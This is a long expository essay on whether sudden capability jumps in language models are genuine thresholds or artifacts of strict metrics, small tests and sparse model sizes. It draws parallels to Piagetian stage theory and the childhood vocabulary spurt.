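# Are Capability Jumps in Language Models Real Stages or Measurement Artifacts?

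## What counts as a jump in a language model and as a stage in a child

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots, learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. When developers test these models, a score that has stayed near zero occasionally shoots up after a small change in a model's size, data or training time. This is a capability jump, and researchers disagree about its cause. Some think it comes from how the tests are scored. Others think the model really crosses a threshold. A third group thinks a smooth overall curve is the sum of many small jumps at different times.

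Psychologists had a similar argument about children. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that a child's thinking passes through a fixed series of stages, each with its own way of solving problems. His critics thought that children improved gradually and that Piaget had divided this improvement into stages for convenience. Vague criteria for what counts as a stage obscured much of the controversy, as Fischer and Bullock complained in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children* (1984), but psychologists did improve the criteria, and most of them make sense for a machine too. In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar already applied tests from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with sudden change, to a small neural network to see whether it developed in Piaget's stages.

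### Training and measuring a model

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behavior depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. At each training step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Training consists mostly of repeating this step over billions or trillions of tokens. As Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Nobody programs in a rule for addition, so when a model turns out to be able to add, how it does so is an open question.

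The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came at position i, the loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

A token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half and about 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred, so a lower sum is better.

Checkpoints are copies of the model that developers save during training. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting values of the weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed are rather like two children with the same schooling, who may or may not turn out alike. Scale means the size of a model, the size of its training data, or its training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train it.

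A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested models on short stories in which one character moves an object, with or without another character seeing it. The model then completes a sentence about where the other character will look. The researchers took the probabilities of the starting place and the final place and computed log₂(p(start)/p(end)). If the character missed the move, the starting place is the right answer, so they counted any value above zero as correct and anything else as wrong. Suppose a model favors the final place 52 to 48 at one checkpoint and the starting place 52 to 48 at a slightly later one. The log-odds barely change, but the answer goes from wrong to right. The argument that jumps are measurement artifacts starts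 from this difference between the two scores.

### Three jumps and two kinds of comparison

Suppose a laboratory trains five models, each ten times the size of the one before, and gives each the same hundred three-digit addition problems. The four smaller models each get two or three right, and the largest gets eighty. Three-digit addition is an emergent ability if nobody could have predicted the largest model's score by extrapolating from the smaller models. The jump is a difference between two separately trained models, not a sudden improvement in any one model.

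Grokking happens within a single training run. For example, a small network might learn to add on a clock with 97 hours, where 90 plus 10 makes 3. It trains on half of the possible sums and soon gets all of those right, but it fails on the other half, so it has apparently only memorized the answers. Training continues long after it seems to have stopped helping, and then accuracy on the unseen sums climbs steeply to near perfection.

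In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in the prompt to improve its predictions or answers, with no change to its weights. For example, if a ship's invented name appears early in a story and the first part of the name appears again later, a trained model can complete it, even though the name was not in its training data. Models lack this ability at the start of training and gain much of it in a short period. Researchers connect this gain with the formation of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

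Researchers identify emergent abilities by comparing different models, whereas they observe grokking and the onset of in-context learning by following one model through training. In psychology, these methods correspond to cross-sectional studies, which compare different children at different ages, and longitudinal studies, which test the same children repeatedly.

Each design can mislead, and the cross-sectional one can either hide a sudden change or make a gradual one look sudden. If a hundred children each master a task overnight, at ages spread evenly between five and eight, the group's average score rises gradually over three years and hides the jump each child made. With language models, the opposite error is usually the greater risk. If each model is ten times the size of the last, steady improvement between two sizes goes unmeasured and looks like a leap. Laboratories also tend to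 train only one large model per size, whereas a psychologist would test dozens of children per age, so a single point on the curve may partly reflect the model's random seed.

Cross-sectional averages are also weak evidence about order. In a reply printed with Brainerd's *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (1978), Kurt Fischer complained that psychologists typically found a lower mean age for passing one task than for passing another and inferred that children acquire the two skills in that order. He wanted them either to follow children over time or to check each child's passes and failures, since a fixed order implies that no child passes the later task while failing the earlier one.

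Researchers can easily do both kinds of study at once with models, provided that someone has kept the checkpoints. Rivière and colleagues compared several sizes of Olmo2 and Pythia, two families of models with public checkpoints, and followed each model through training. The Pythia models, which had seen roughly a tenth as much text, performed at chance on the belief stories whatever their size. The smallest Olmo2 model also performed at chance, even though it had seen far more text than they had. Only the two larger Olmo2 models improved, and only late in the first phase of training. Someone comparing only finished models would have concluded that size matters a great deal if they had used Olmo2, but not at all if they had used Pythia.

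### Piaget's stages and the glasses of liquid

Piaget's list usually has three or four stages, though Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*, also finds versions with five and six. In the four-stage version, the infant's intelligence is at first practical and consists of acting on things (the sensorimotor stage). The child can then think about things that are out of sight (the preoperational stage). From about six or seven, the child can reason logically about concrete objects (concrete operations), and from ten or twelve, about hypotheses (formal operations). A child may go through the stages quickly or slowly but cannot skip one. Piaget insisted that the stages were natural divisions and not just a classification made up by psychologists.

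The best-known test of the transition to concrete operations is the conservation-of-liquid task, which van der Maas and Molenaar describe in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (1995). A child sees two identical glasses holding the same amount of liquid. The experimenter pours the liquid from one into a third glass of a different shape and asks whether the third glass holds more than the untouched one, less, or the same amount. Children who conserve understand that pouring doesn't change the amount, while nonconservers say the glass with the higher level holds more.

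Very young children score at chance on such tasks, those between four and six score below chance, and older children score above it. A child who was guessing would score at chance, but the five-year-old does worse because she consistently applies a rule, that higher means more. What she learns later therefore replaces that rule. Rivière and colleagues found a similar dip below chance in the two larger Olmo2 models. When a character held a false belief and the final sentence contained no word such as "thinks", both models did systematically worse than chance, favoring the object's real location.

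### What psychologists asked of a stage

The argument over Piaget was largely about four properties: abruptness, concurrence, structure and order. Fischer and Bullock list John Flavell's 1971 paper *Stage-related properties of cognitive development* among the works that specified the criteria.

The evidence on abruptness went against Piaget. His collaborator Bärbel Inhelder had suggested that concrete-operational skills are absent before five or six, arrive rapidly, and are nearly all present by eight. Charles Brainerd reviewed later findings, which showed smooth change instead. Children can order things by size before the stage is supposed to begin, they conserve number fairly early and area very late, and they do not grasp that a class must be at least as large as its subclasses until the age range of the next stage. Brainerd thought a real spurt would have been good evidence for a stage,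 because it would point to a common cause behind the new skills, as hormones cause the growth spurt at puberty.

Those scattered ages also count against concurrence, the idea that the skills of a stage should arrive together. Piaget himself reported that children conserve number from six or seven, mass from eight and weight from ten, and he called such lags *décalage*. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, report that most studies failed to find high correlations between the various concrete-operational abilities. Even high correlations would have been weak evidence, since any two things that grow with age will tend to correlate. Fischer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between young children's skill at classification and their shoe size for this reason. The same caution applies to any two abilities that improve with scale. Flavell later gave stage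 theorists some support, suggesting that a child's mind may be more uniform at the beginning and end of learning something than in the middle, and that development might look more stage-like to someone who knew where to look.

Structure means that one underlying organization produces all the behaviors of a stage, which equal scores on different tasks cannot establish. Gelman and Baillargeon describe an experiment in which Osherson derived two sets of problems, one about lengths and one about classes, from the same logical model of concrete operations. Children did about equally well on both sets, but their error patterns differed, which suggests that they were not solving the two sets in the same way.

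Order fared better, at least within a single domain. Children do seem to conserve amount first, then weight, then volume. The order is less regular across domains. In one longitudinal study that Gelman and Baillargeon cite, 13 children understood class inclusion before they conserved amount, 12 did so after, and 13 passed both at the same time. Brainerd made the more basic objection that some sequences, which he called measurement sequences, follow from the tests themselves. If multiplying is repeated addition, nobody can multiply before they can add, so we learn nothing about stages from finding that children learn addition first. Thomas Berndt replied that a child who memorizes the times tables might well multiply first, so the logical relation between two tasks does not determine how people actually do them. Both points apply to Rivière and colleagues' finding that models generally learn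 to report where an object is before they can say where a character believes it is. Tracking the object is nearly part of the harder task, so the order is reassuring about the tests but weak evidence of a stage.

Brainerd's main question was whether stages explain anything. Suppose a mother asks why her son sucks his thumb, and a psychoanalyst tells her that he is in the oral stage. Unless someone can identify the oral stage apart from the thumb-sucking, the answer only restates the behavior. Brainerd argued that to explain anything, a stage must describe behaviors that change with age, name the causes of the change, and supply a way to measure those causes independently of the behavior. He thought that Piaget's stages only partly met the second requirement and failed the third. Robert Ennis answered that the standard was too strict, since atoms and genes explained a good deal before anyone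 could measure them separately.

Ennis has a point about young sciences, but the strict standard is a reasonable goal for research on language models. Brainerd's example of a stage theory that might meet it was a 1929 account of salamander embryos, which matched each new movement to events in the nervous system that a biologist could observe separately. Researchers can similarly examine a language model's internals at every checkpoint. Saying that a model can add "because the ability emerged at this size" has the same flaw as the thumb-sucking explanation, and researchers who have the weights can look for a better one.

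Fischer and Bullock reported in 1984 that researchers nearly agreed that children do not develop in stages as Piaget defined them, because change is gradual, uneven across domains and different from child to child. Development does have some weaker features of stages, including orderly sequences within a domain and periods of fairly rapid reorganization across many, but not all, domains.

### Speed, kind and predictability

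People who argue over whether a jump is "real" are often arguing about different questions: how fast the change was, whether it was a change in kind, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

A change can be fast without being a change in kind, as when a child grows quickly in adolescence. Van der Maas and Molenaar add that a curve can accelerate steeply without a true discontinuity, so a steep rise alone doesn't show that the system has switched from one stable way of behaving to another.

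*Does Cognitive Development Progress Through Distinct Stages?* illustrates change of kind by contrasting a pine tree, which gets a little wider each year, with a ladybug, which turns into a quite different creature during its life. A child who replaces the rule "higher means more" with "pouring changes nothing" has changed in kind, however long that takes. A change of kind can also be small. Fischer and Bullock remark that learning addition may change a child's behavior qualitatively and still hardly deserve to be called a new level, which is relevant when the emergent ability in a language model is addition. A rising score may also reflect the wrong change. Late in its training, the largest Olmo2 model became sensitive to the word "thinks", and its accuracy then dropped suddenly on stories whose character had watched the object move and knew where it was. This seems more like a habit of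 treating "thinks" as a hint that somebody is mistaken than a grasp of belief.

Whether a change is predictable depends as much on the forecaster as on the change itself. Someone who has watched a caterpillar become a butterfly can predict what the next caterpillar will do, which nobody could who had seen only caterpillars. An emergent ability is defined as one that extrapolating from smaller models did not predict, so a better method of extrapolation could mean that an ability no longer counts as emergent, even though the models are the same. Grokking is defined by the timing and sharpness of the rise in performance, and a stage requires a change of kind. Evidence that settles whether a change meets one of these definitions may therefore not settle whether it meets the others.

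Developers and governments want to know in advance whether a model will be able to help make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and much of their evidence comes from smaller models and earlier checkpoints. If these abilities grow steadily even when test scores jump, a better measure would give warning in time. But if they appear at a threshold with no earlier sign, safeguards have to be ready before any test shows they are needed.

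## The case that the metric creates the jump

The term "emergent abilities" comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these abilities had probably been growing all along. On their account, a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with size, but the way researchers score answers makes this improvement look like a jump. Small test sets and a shortage of large models make the jump look sharper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested because of this argument.

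The argument's only premise about the models themselves is that their loss falls smoothly as they grow. Researchers have confirmed this many times, so the main task is to show how a smooth fall in loss could produce a sudden jump in scores.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer is L tokens long. If a mistake on one token makes mistakes on the others neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply, and the model gets the whole answer right with probability

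p × p × … × p = p^L

When L = 10, a model with p = 0.5 gets the whole answer right with probability 0.001. That probability rises to 0.35 at p = 0.9 and 0.90 at p = 0.99. A model that has improved from p = 0.5 to 0.9 has made most of the possible progress on single tokens, but if only a perfect answer earns credit, it still fails about two times in three. Improving from 0.9 to 0.99 then raises its score by 0.55.

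The loss on a token is −ln p, so p = exp(−loss). For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues let the loss fall as a power of model size, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of weights, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The chance of a perfect answer is then

accuracy(N) ≈ exp(−L · (N/c)^α)

Suppose the loss halves whenever the model becomes ten times larger, and the smallest model starts at p = 0.5.

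| Relative model size | Loss per token | p | All ten tokens right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 3% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 18% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 42% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 65% | 0.4 |

The first tenfold increase adds 21 points to p but only 3 to the exact-match score, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct. The third adds 8 points to p and 24 to exact match. The last column, L(1 − p), approximates token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. It falls with each tenfold increase, and the first produces the largest drop.

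Taking logarithms twice turns the accuracy formula into a straight line:

ln(−ln accuracy) = ln L + α ln(N/c)

A longer answer raises this line by ln L without changing its slope. On the usual plot, with model size on a logarithmic axis, the rise therefore moves toward larger models and follows a longer flat stretch, but gets no steeper. It looks instantaneous mainly because laboratories train so few large models. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had four models, and the largest, with 175 billion weights, was 26 times the size of the next largest. Under the table's assumptions, a ten-token score could rise from 3% to 27% across a gap that wide, with no model measured in between.

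Multiple-choice questions can produce the effect even with short answers, because the score on a question flips as soon as the right option overtakes the best wrong one, as in the 52-to-48 example earlier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism as a threshold on a continuous hidden score. The average across a whole test jumps only if many questions cross their thresholds within a narrow range of model sizes; otherwise it rises gradually.

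### When one mistake leads to another

Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. With p = 0.9 and ten tokens, a model whose errors are independent gets 35% of answers completely right. If all its errors fall in the same tenth of the answers, it gets 90% completely right with the same p. Clustering like this would make exact match much less misleading than the formula implies.

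On long, repetitive tasks, however, accuracy seems to depart from the formula in the other direction. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five of that year's leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that repeat one operation many times. The models replaced each letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet, added long integers, or multiplied strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, all without a calculator or code. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, accuracy would decay exponentially with length. The researchers rejected that pattern on all 19 of their curves, each for one model on one version of a task. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short strings, then collapsed around a characteristic length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

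*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found one likely cause. The models in the study kept a running total of numbers they looked up in a list. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, although models that reasoned at length before answering did not.

So long answers are probably harder than p^L implies, which if anything strengthens the case against exact match. The support is only indirect, though, because Hou and colleagues varied task length, not model size.

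Sinha and colleagues also turn the formula around to ask how long a task a model can finish. With success rate s, the length is

H = ln s / ln p

A model can complete jobs of about 7 steps half the time if its per-step accuracy p is 0.9, 69 steps if p is 0.99, and 693 steps if p is 0.999. Two models that look almost the same on a one-step test can therefore differ tenfold in the length of job they can complete. Even if p^L fully explains a jump, the jump may matter a lot to anyone who needs the whole job done correctly.

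### Successes too rare for the test to register

A model with a true accuracy of 0.1%, like the one with p = 0.5 in the table above, has a 0.999^100, or about 90%, chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. Most researchers who tested it this way would report that it couldn't do the task at all. They would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing one success. Exact match pushes the scores of small models so close to zero that they are indistinguishable from zero on a small test.

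Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured very low success rates while keeping the strict metric. Instead of writing thousands of new questions, they had a model answer the same question up to 100,000 times, until it passed r times. If that took K attempts, they estimated its success rate as r/K. They trained models with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion weights and found that small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and that this rate rose steadily with size.

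They then used the smaller models to predict the largest model's performance. Their best result was on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the model achieved 5.990%. On a task of naming the film that a row of emoji describes, they predicted 0.31% and the model achieved 0.26%. That forecast is still reasonably close, and researchers often cite this task as an emergent ability, the kind that supposedly can't be predicted from smaller models.

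The same study contains some of the best evidence against the metric explanation. If p^L and a power law are right, ln(−ln accuracy) should fall in a straight line against the logarithm of model size. The emoji task, HumanEval and a task about dates all fit this prediction well. Hu and colleagues then tried eight tasks built around deliberately odd patterns in the prompt, and on five of them the line bent downward, meaning that improvement sped up. They proved that a chain of steps, each improving by its own power law, can only bend the line the other way, because the hardest steps hold back the total once the easy ones are nearly perfect. Such a chain therefore can't explain those five curves. Each task had only 20 questions and the models were tiny, so the curves are hardly decisive, but they show what evidence against the metric explanation would look like.

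### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and jumps made to order

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on arithmetic first, because GPT-3's arithmetic was a prominent example of emergence. They tested the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size when they scored the outputs by exact match, but improved steadily when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. They also generated extra problems to detect rare successes, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, consistent with p^L.

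Because the outputs were identical, the difference between the two curves must come from the scoring. It is less clear that the second curve is smooth, since it has only four points and there could be a step in the 26-fold gap before the largest model. Token edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic. The sum of 1234 and 5678 is 6912, and if each digit is a token, 6913 and 5912 are equally close to it, although one is off by 1 and the other by 1,000. Hu and colleagues make a related objection to the change of metric, which is that people usually care whether the answer is right and can't learn much about that from a smooth substitute.

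The second study was a survey of BIG-Bench, a public collection of at least 220 tasks. For most model families, only the published scores were available. Schaeffer and colleagues used a formula that divides the total rise in a score by the typical change between neighboring model sizes:

emergence score = ± (highest − lowest) / √(median of squared changes between neighboring sizes)

The sign is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest score does. If five models of increasing size get 2, 3, 2, 3 and 80 problems right, the formula gives 78. If they get 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, it gives 4.

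"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that if an ability really appears suddenly, the jump should show up under any sensible metric. Of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks, at most 5 showed possible jumps. Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities involved only four metrics, and two of them, exact match and the usual multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

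The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two metrics that most tasks use would account for most of the jumps anyway. Comparing metrics on the same task is a better test, and Schaeffer and colleagues could do this for Google's LaMDA models because their outputs were public. When they took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under the multiple-choice score and rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. For a two-way question, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right option. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a Brier score can improve even if the model gets no better at picking the right option.

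BIG-Bench is so large that a few jumps would probably appear by chance even if every ability grew smoothly. With 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations in which to look for a jump.

For their last line of evidence, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they counted only the photographs whose error was below a cutoff. With certain cutoffs, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar jumps in networks that classify handwritten characters and digits when they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a short series correctly.

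This is the cleanest of the three demonstrations because the researchers controlled everything. It shows that a metric can create a jump in a system that improves smoothly, but not that this happened with GPT-3. The researchers also chose cutoffs that produced a jump, though their aim was to show that this was possible.

### The childhood vocabulary explosion

Many children go through a similar jump sometime in their second year, when they begin to learn words much faster than before. McMurray (2007), in *Defusing the childhood vocabulary explosion*, showed that the number of words a child knows can accelerate without either of two causes that theorists had proposed. Some thought that the child had suddenly realized that things have names, and others that known words help the child work out new ones.

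Imagine a child who is learning 10,000 words at once. Each word gains one point per time step, and the child knows a word once its points reach a threshold, which is higher for harder words. The child never gets any better at learning. McMurray gave the thresholds a bell-shaped spread around 4,000 steps, so that there were a few easy words and many of middling difficulty. Suppose that the standard deviation is 1,000 steps. The child then knows every word whose threshold lies below the current step t, and the total is

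words known at step t = 10,000 · Φ((t − 4,000)/1,000)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. The child learns about 13 words in the first thousand steps, 214 in the second, 1,359 in the third and 3,413 in the fourth. The speed of learning at any moment is simply the height of the bell curve at that point. It therefore rises until the child reaches words of average difficulty and falls after that.

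The total accelerates wherever there are more words at the next level of difficulty than at the last, even if the curve isn't a bell. McMurray thought a bell likely because a word's difficulty is the sum of many separate influences, such as its sound, its frequency and the contexts in which it occurs, and sums of many independent influences tend toward that shape. Learning also accelerated both when he let each learned word make the remaining ones easier and when he let it make them harder. Mitchell and McMurray (2009), in *On Leveraged Learning in Lexical Acquisition and Its Relationship to Acceleration*, later found that help from known words can change the timing and shape of an acceleration but can't create one.

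Whether vocabulary growth accelerates then depends on how difficulty is distributed across words. Mayor and Plunkett (2010) dispute McMurray's account in *Vocabulary Spurt*. They start from Zipf's law, which says that the hundredth most common word occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one. If a child must hear any word a fixed number of times to learn it, the hundredth word takes a hundred times as long to learn as the first, and the two-hundredth takes two hundred times as long, so vocabulary grows in a straight line. They also found no spurt in a simulation with 2.6 million words of real parental speech. Growth had accelerated in McMurray's own simulation with word frequencies because he used the logarithms of those frequencies. Mayor and Plunkett concluded that the child's capacity to learn must increase.

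The objection refutes McMurray's suggestion that word frequencies alone could produce the explosion, at least if raw frequency is the right measure. It doesn't refute his general argument, because frequency is a poor guide to how hard a word is, as Mayor and Plunkett themselves point out. Children probably also become better learners. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* pooled eye-movement data from more than 2,500 children and found that they recognize words faster and more accurately as they get older, but that the improvement is continuous.

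A later study tested the rival theories more directly by including children who hear two languages. A spurt that comes from a single insight about names should appear in both languages at about the same time, while one that comes from accumulated experience should appear earlier in the language the child hears more. *Testing theories of the vocabulary spurt with monolingual and bilingual infants* (2024) followed 45 children between 16 and 30 months who were learning English, French or both, and measured their vocabularies 617 times in all. Seventy-six percent had a spurt in at least one kind of vocabulary count. Children who heard more of a language had earlier spurts in it, and bilingual children were less likely to have one in their weaker language. When the researchers combined the two languages, children who heard both about equally had later and gentler spurts than the others.

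These results favor accumulated experience over a sudden insight, though they don't show whether difficulty has McMurray's bell shape. The 76% also comes from a lenient test, because each child had several chances to show a spurt. In *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, Ganger and Brent (2004) had used a stricter comparison of curves and found a spurt in only 5 of 38 children.

### The same total from different questions

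McMurray's mechanism and p^L are easy to confuse because both turn steady progress into an accelerating score. The p^L effect arises within a single question that needs many parts to be right at once, while McMurray's arises across questions that the learner masters at different times.

Suppose a language model scores 50% on a test of ten-token problems. If p^L fully explains the score and the problems are equally hard, the model gets each problem right about half the time. If McMurray's explanation fully accounts for the score, the model always gets half of the problems right and never the other half. The average is 50% in both cases, but a researcher could tell them apart by giving the model each problem many times and looking at the results for each problem separately.

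There is good evidence that averages over questions mislead people about language models. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studied what happens when a model gets many attempts at a problem. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over 128 mathematics problems, success improved much more slowly and followed a curve whose shape matched no individual problem's, because the set included some problems that the model almost never solved.

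*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined six sets of questions on which models show emergent abilities. On the hardest questions, models got worse with size before they got better. On the easiest, they got better, then worse, then steadily better. These opposite trends can cancel out, so the flat stretch before a jump may hide a lot of change. Not all of that change is smooth growth, because performance on the hard questions changed direction even when measured with a continuous metric.

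Educational testers have long dealt with this problem by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty separately. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) applies their method to 6,612 model checkpoints and 37,682 questions, and finds that estimated ability rises predictably with training compute. We would expect roughly this result if many of the bumps in test scores came from the questions.

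### Where rescoring stops

Schaeffer and colleagues think some of the claimed emergent abilities were mirages, but they say language models may have real ones. Schaeffer was bolder in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), where he says of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

Finding a smooth curve after the large model exists doesn't show that the ability could have been predicted. Prediction requires knowing beforehand which smooth quantity to watch and how it will translate into the ability people care about. Schaeffer and Koyejo were themselves among the researchers asking, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), why specific abilities were still so hard to forecast when the loss was so predictable. Continuous metrics have helped since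 then. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites DataDecide, a project that used them to make results on five well-known benchmarks more than 80% predictable from experiments with a ten-thousandth of the compute.

A jump in a score does not by itself prove that the model has a threshold. Smooth improvement can produce the same curve if the scoring is strict, the test is small, or the mix of questions is uneven, and anyone who claims a real threshold has to rule out these explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends rescoring with a continuous metric, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking inside the model for a quantity that changes before the score does.

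Showing that a metric can create some jumps doesn't prove that no jump is real. A smooth curve doesn't rule out a change of kind either, since such a change can be slow. For example, token edit distance would fall steadily whether a model was gradually learning to carry digits or only getting better at guessing the first and last digits.

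## The case that some abilities do appear at a threshold

Researchers who believe in real thresholds accept that a strict metric can exaggerate a jump. They claim that some abilities are missing from weaker models under any metric, and start to improve only after training has brought a model to a certain point. The evidence for this has improved since 2022, mainly because researchers began to follow many checkpoints instead of relying on a handful of finished models.

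### The sizes at which scores left chance

Wei and colleagues borrowed the idea of emergence from physics, where a small change in a quantity, such as the temperature of water, can change how a system behaves. They called an ability emergent if scores stayed close to chance up to some model size and then rose well above chance. In many of their examples, a model performs a task after seeing a few solved problems in its prompt. They also counted as emergent some techniques that help only large models, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

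| Ability | Model family | Weights at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Chain-of-thought on math word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| MMLU, an exam on 57 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion |

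There is no single critical size. On MMLU, the thresholds for the three model families differ fourfold, and the real thresholds could be much lower than the table suggests, because Chinchilla and Gopher each had a model with about 7 billion weights and none between that and the largest. Size also isn't the only factor. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance while the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

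The Word in Context benchmark shows why Wei and colleagues distrusted extrapolation. GPT-3 scored at chance at every size when given one worked example, and its developers suspected its architecture was the cause. PaLM later scored above chance without the redesign they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They classified 67 of them, about a third, as emergent. Another 58 improved smoothly, 45 were tasks on which no model beat chance, and 40 fit none of these groups. Tasks that involved analogies were emergent most often, and arithmetic tasks were emergent less often than they had expected.

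### Wei's replies to the metric argument

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under another metric but thinks people often care about exact success. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary.

This is a good reason to keep using exact match, but a threshold in usefulness doesn't require a threshold in the model.

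Wei's more relevant point is that a smooth substitute metric would be valuable if it let researchers forecast the exact score, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Such a forecast requires predicting the large model's loss from smaller models, then working out which exact-match score corresponds to that loss. The first step now works fairly well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a method that predicts one loss from another at up to about twenty times the training compute. The second step is still hard. Hu and colleagues' forecasts for programming and the emoji task show that it is sometimes possible, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls extrapolating task scores a challenge, even with carefully built metrics.

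An unpredictable score is weak evidence of a threshold, though, because scores can be unpredictable in many ways. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) sorted 28 tasks with unpredictable scores into five patterns. Some scores fell with scale, some rose and fell, some were noisy, some had no trend, and some showed a breakthrough, which is the only pattern that looks like an emergent ability.

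Wei also answers the complaint that laboratories test too few model sizes. If researchers could test every size, the curve would presumably be continuous, since one additional weight wouldn't turn a model that guesses into one that gets 90% right. But the curve would still be flat up to some size and rise after it, and nobody could predict the rise from the flat part. However, a strict metric can also make real progress look flat, so anyone defending a threshold has to show that a continuous score is flat too, or at least bends sharply.

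There is some evidence that some abilities appear at a threshold. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers to six emergent BIG-Bench tasks as LaMDA grew. The loss improved on all six even while the usual scores stayed near chance, which supports the metric explanation. But on the three tasks that required written answers, the loss also began to improve faster at about the size where the usual score began to rise sharply. This change was especially large for transliterating text from the phonetic alphabet. The p^L argument can't easily explain such a change because it assumes that the loss improves smoothly. Loss falls reliably with scale when averaged over all kinds of text, but the loss on one task need not be as smooth.

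### Plotting ability against loss instead of size

If an ability depends on what a model has learned, the loss should predict it better than the number of weights does. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues, tested this with three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights. All three had the same basic design and learned from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, or roughly 60 or 70 per model, and tested each on 12 sets of questions.

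On eight of the twelve tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which means that they gave the correct next token a probability of about 11%, as a geometric average. Their scores then climbed gradually. The test format can't be the whole explanation, since scores on a reading test in nearly the same format as MMLU improved from the start.

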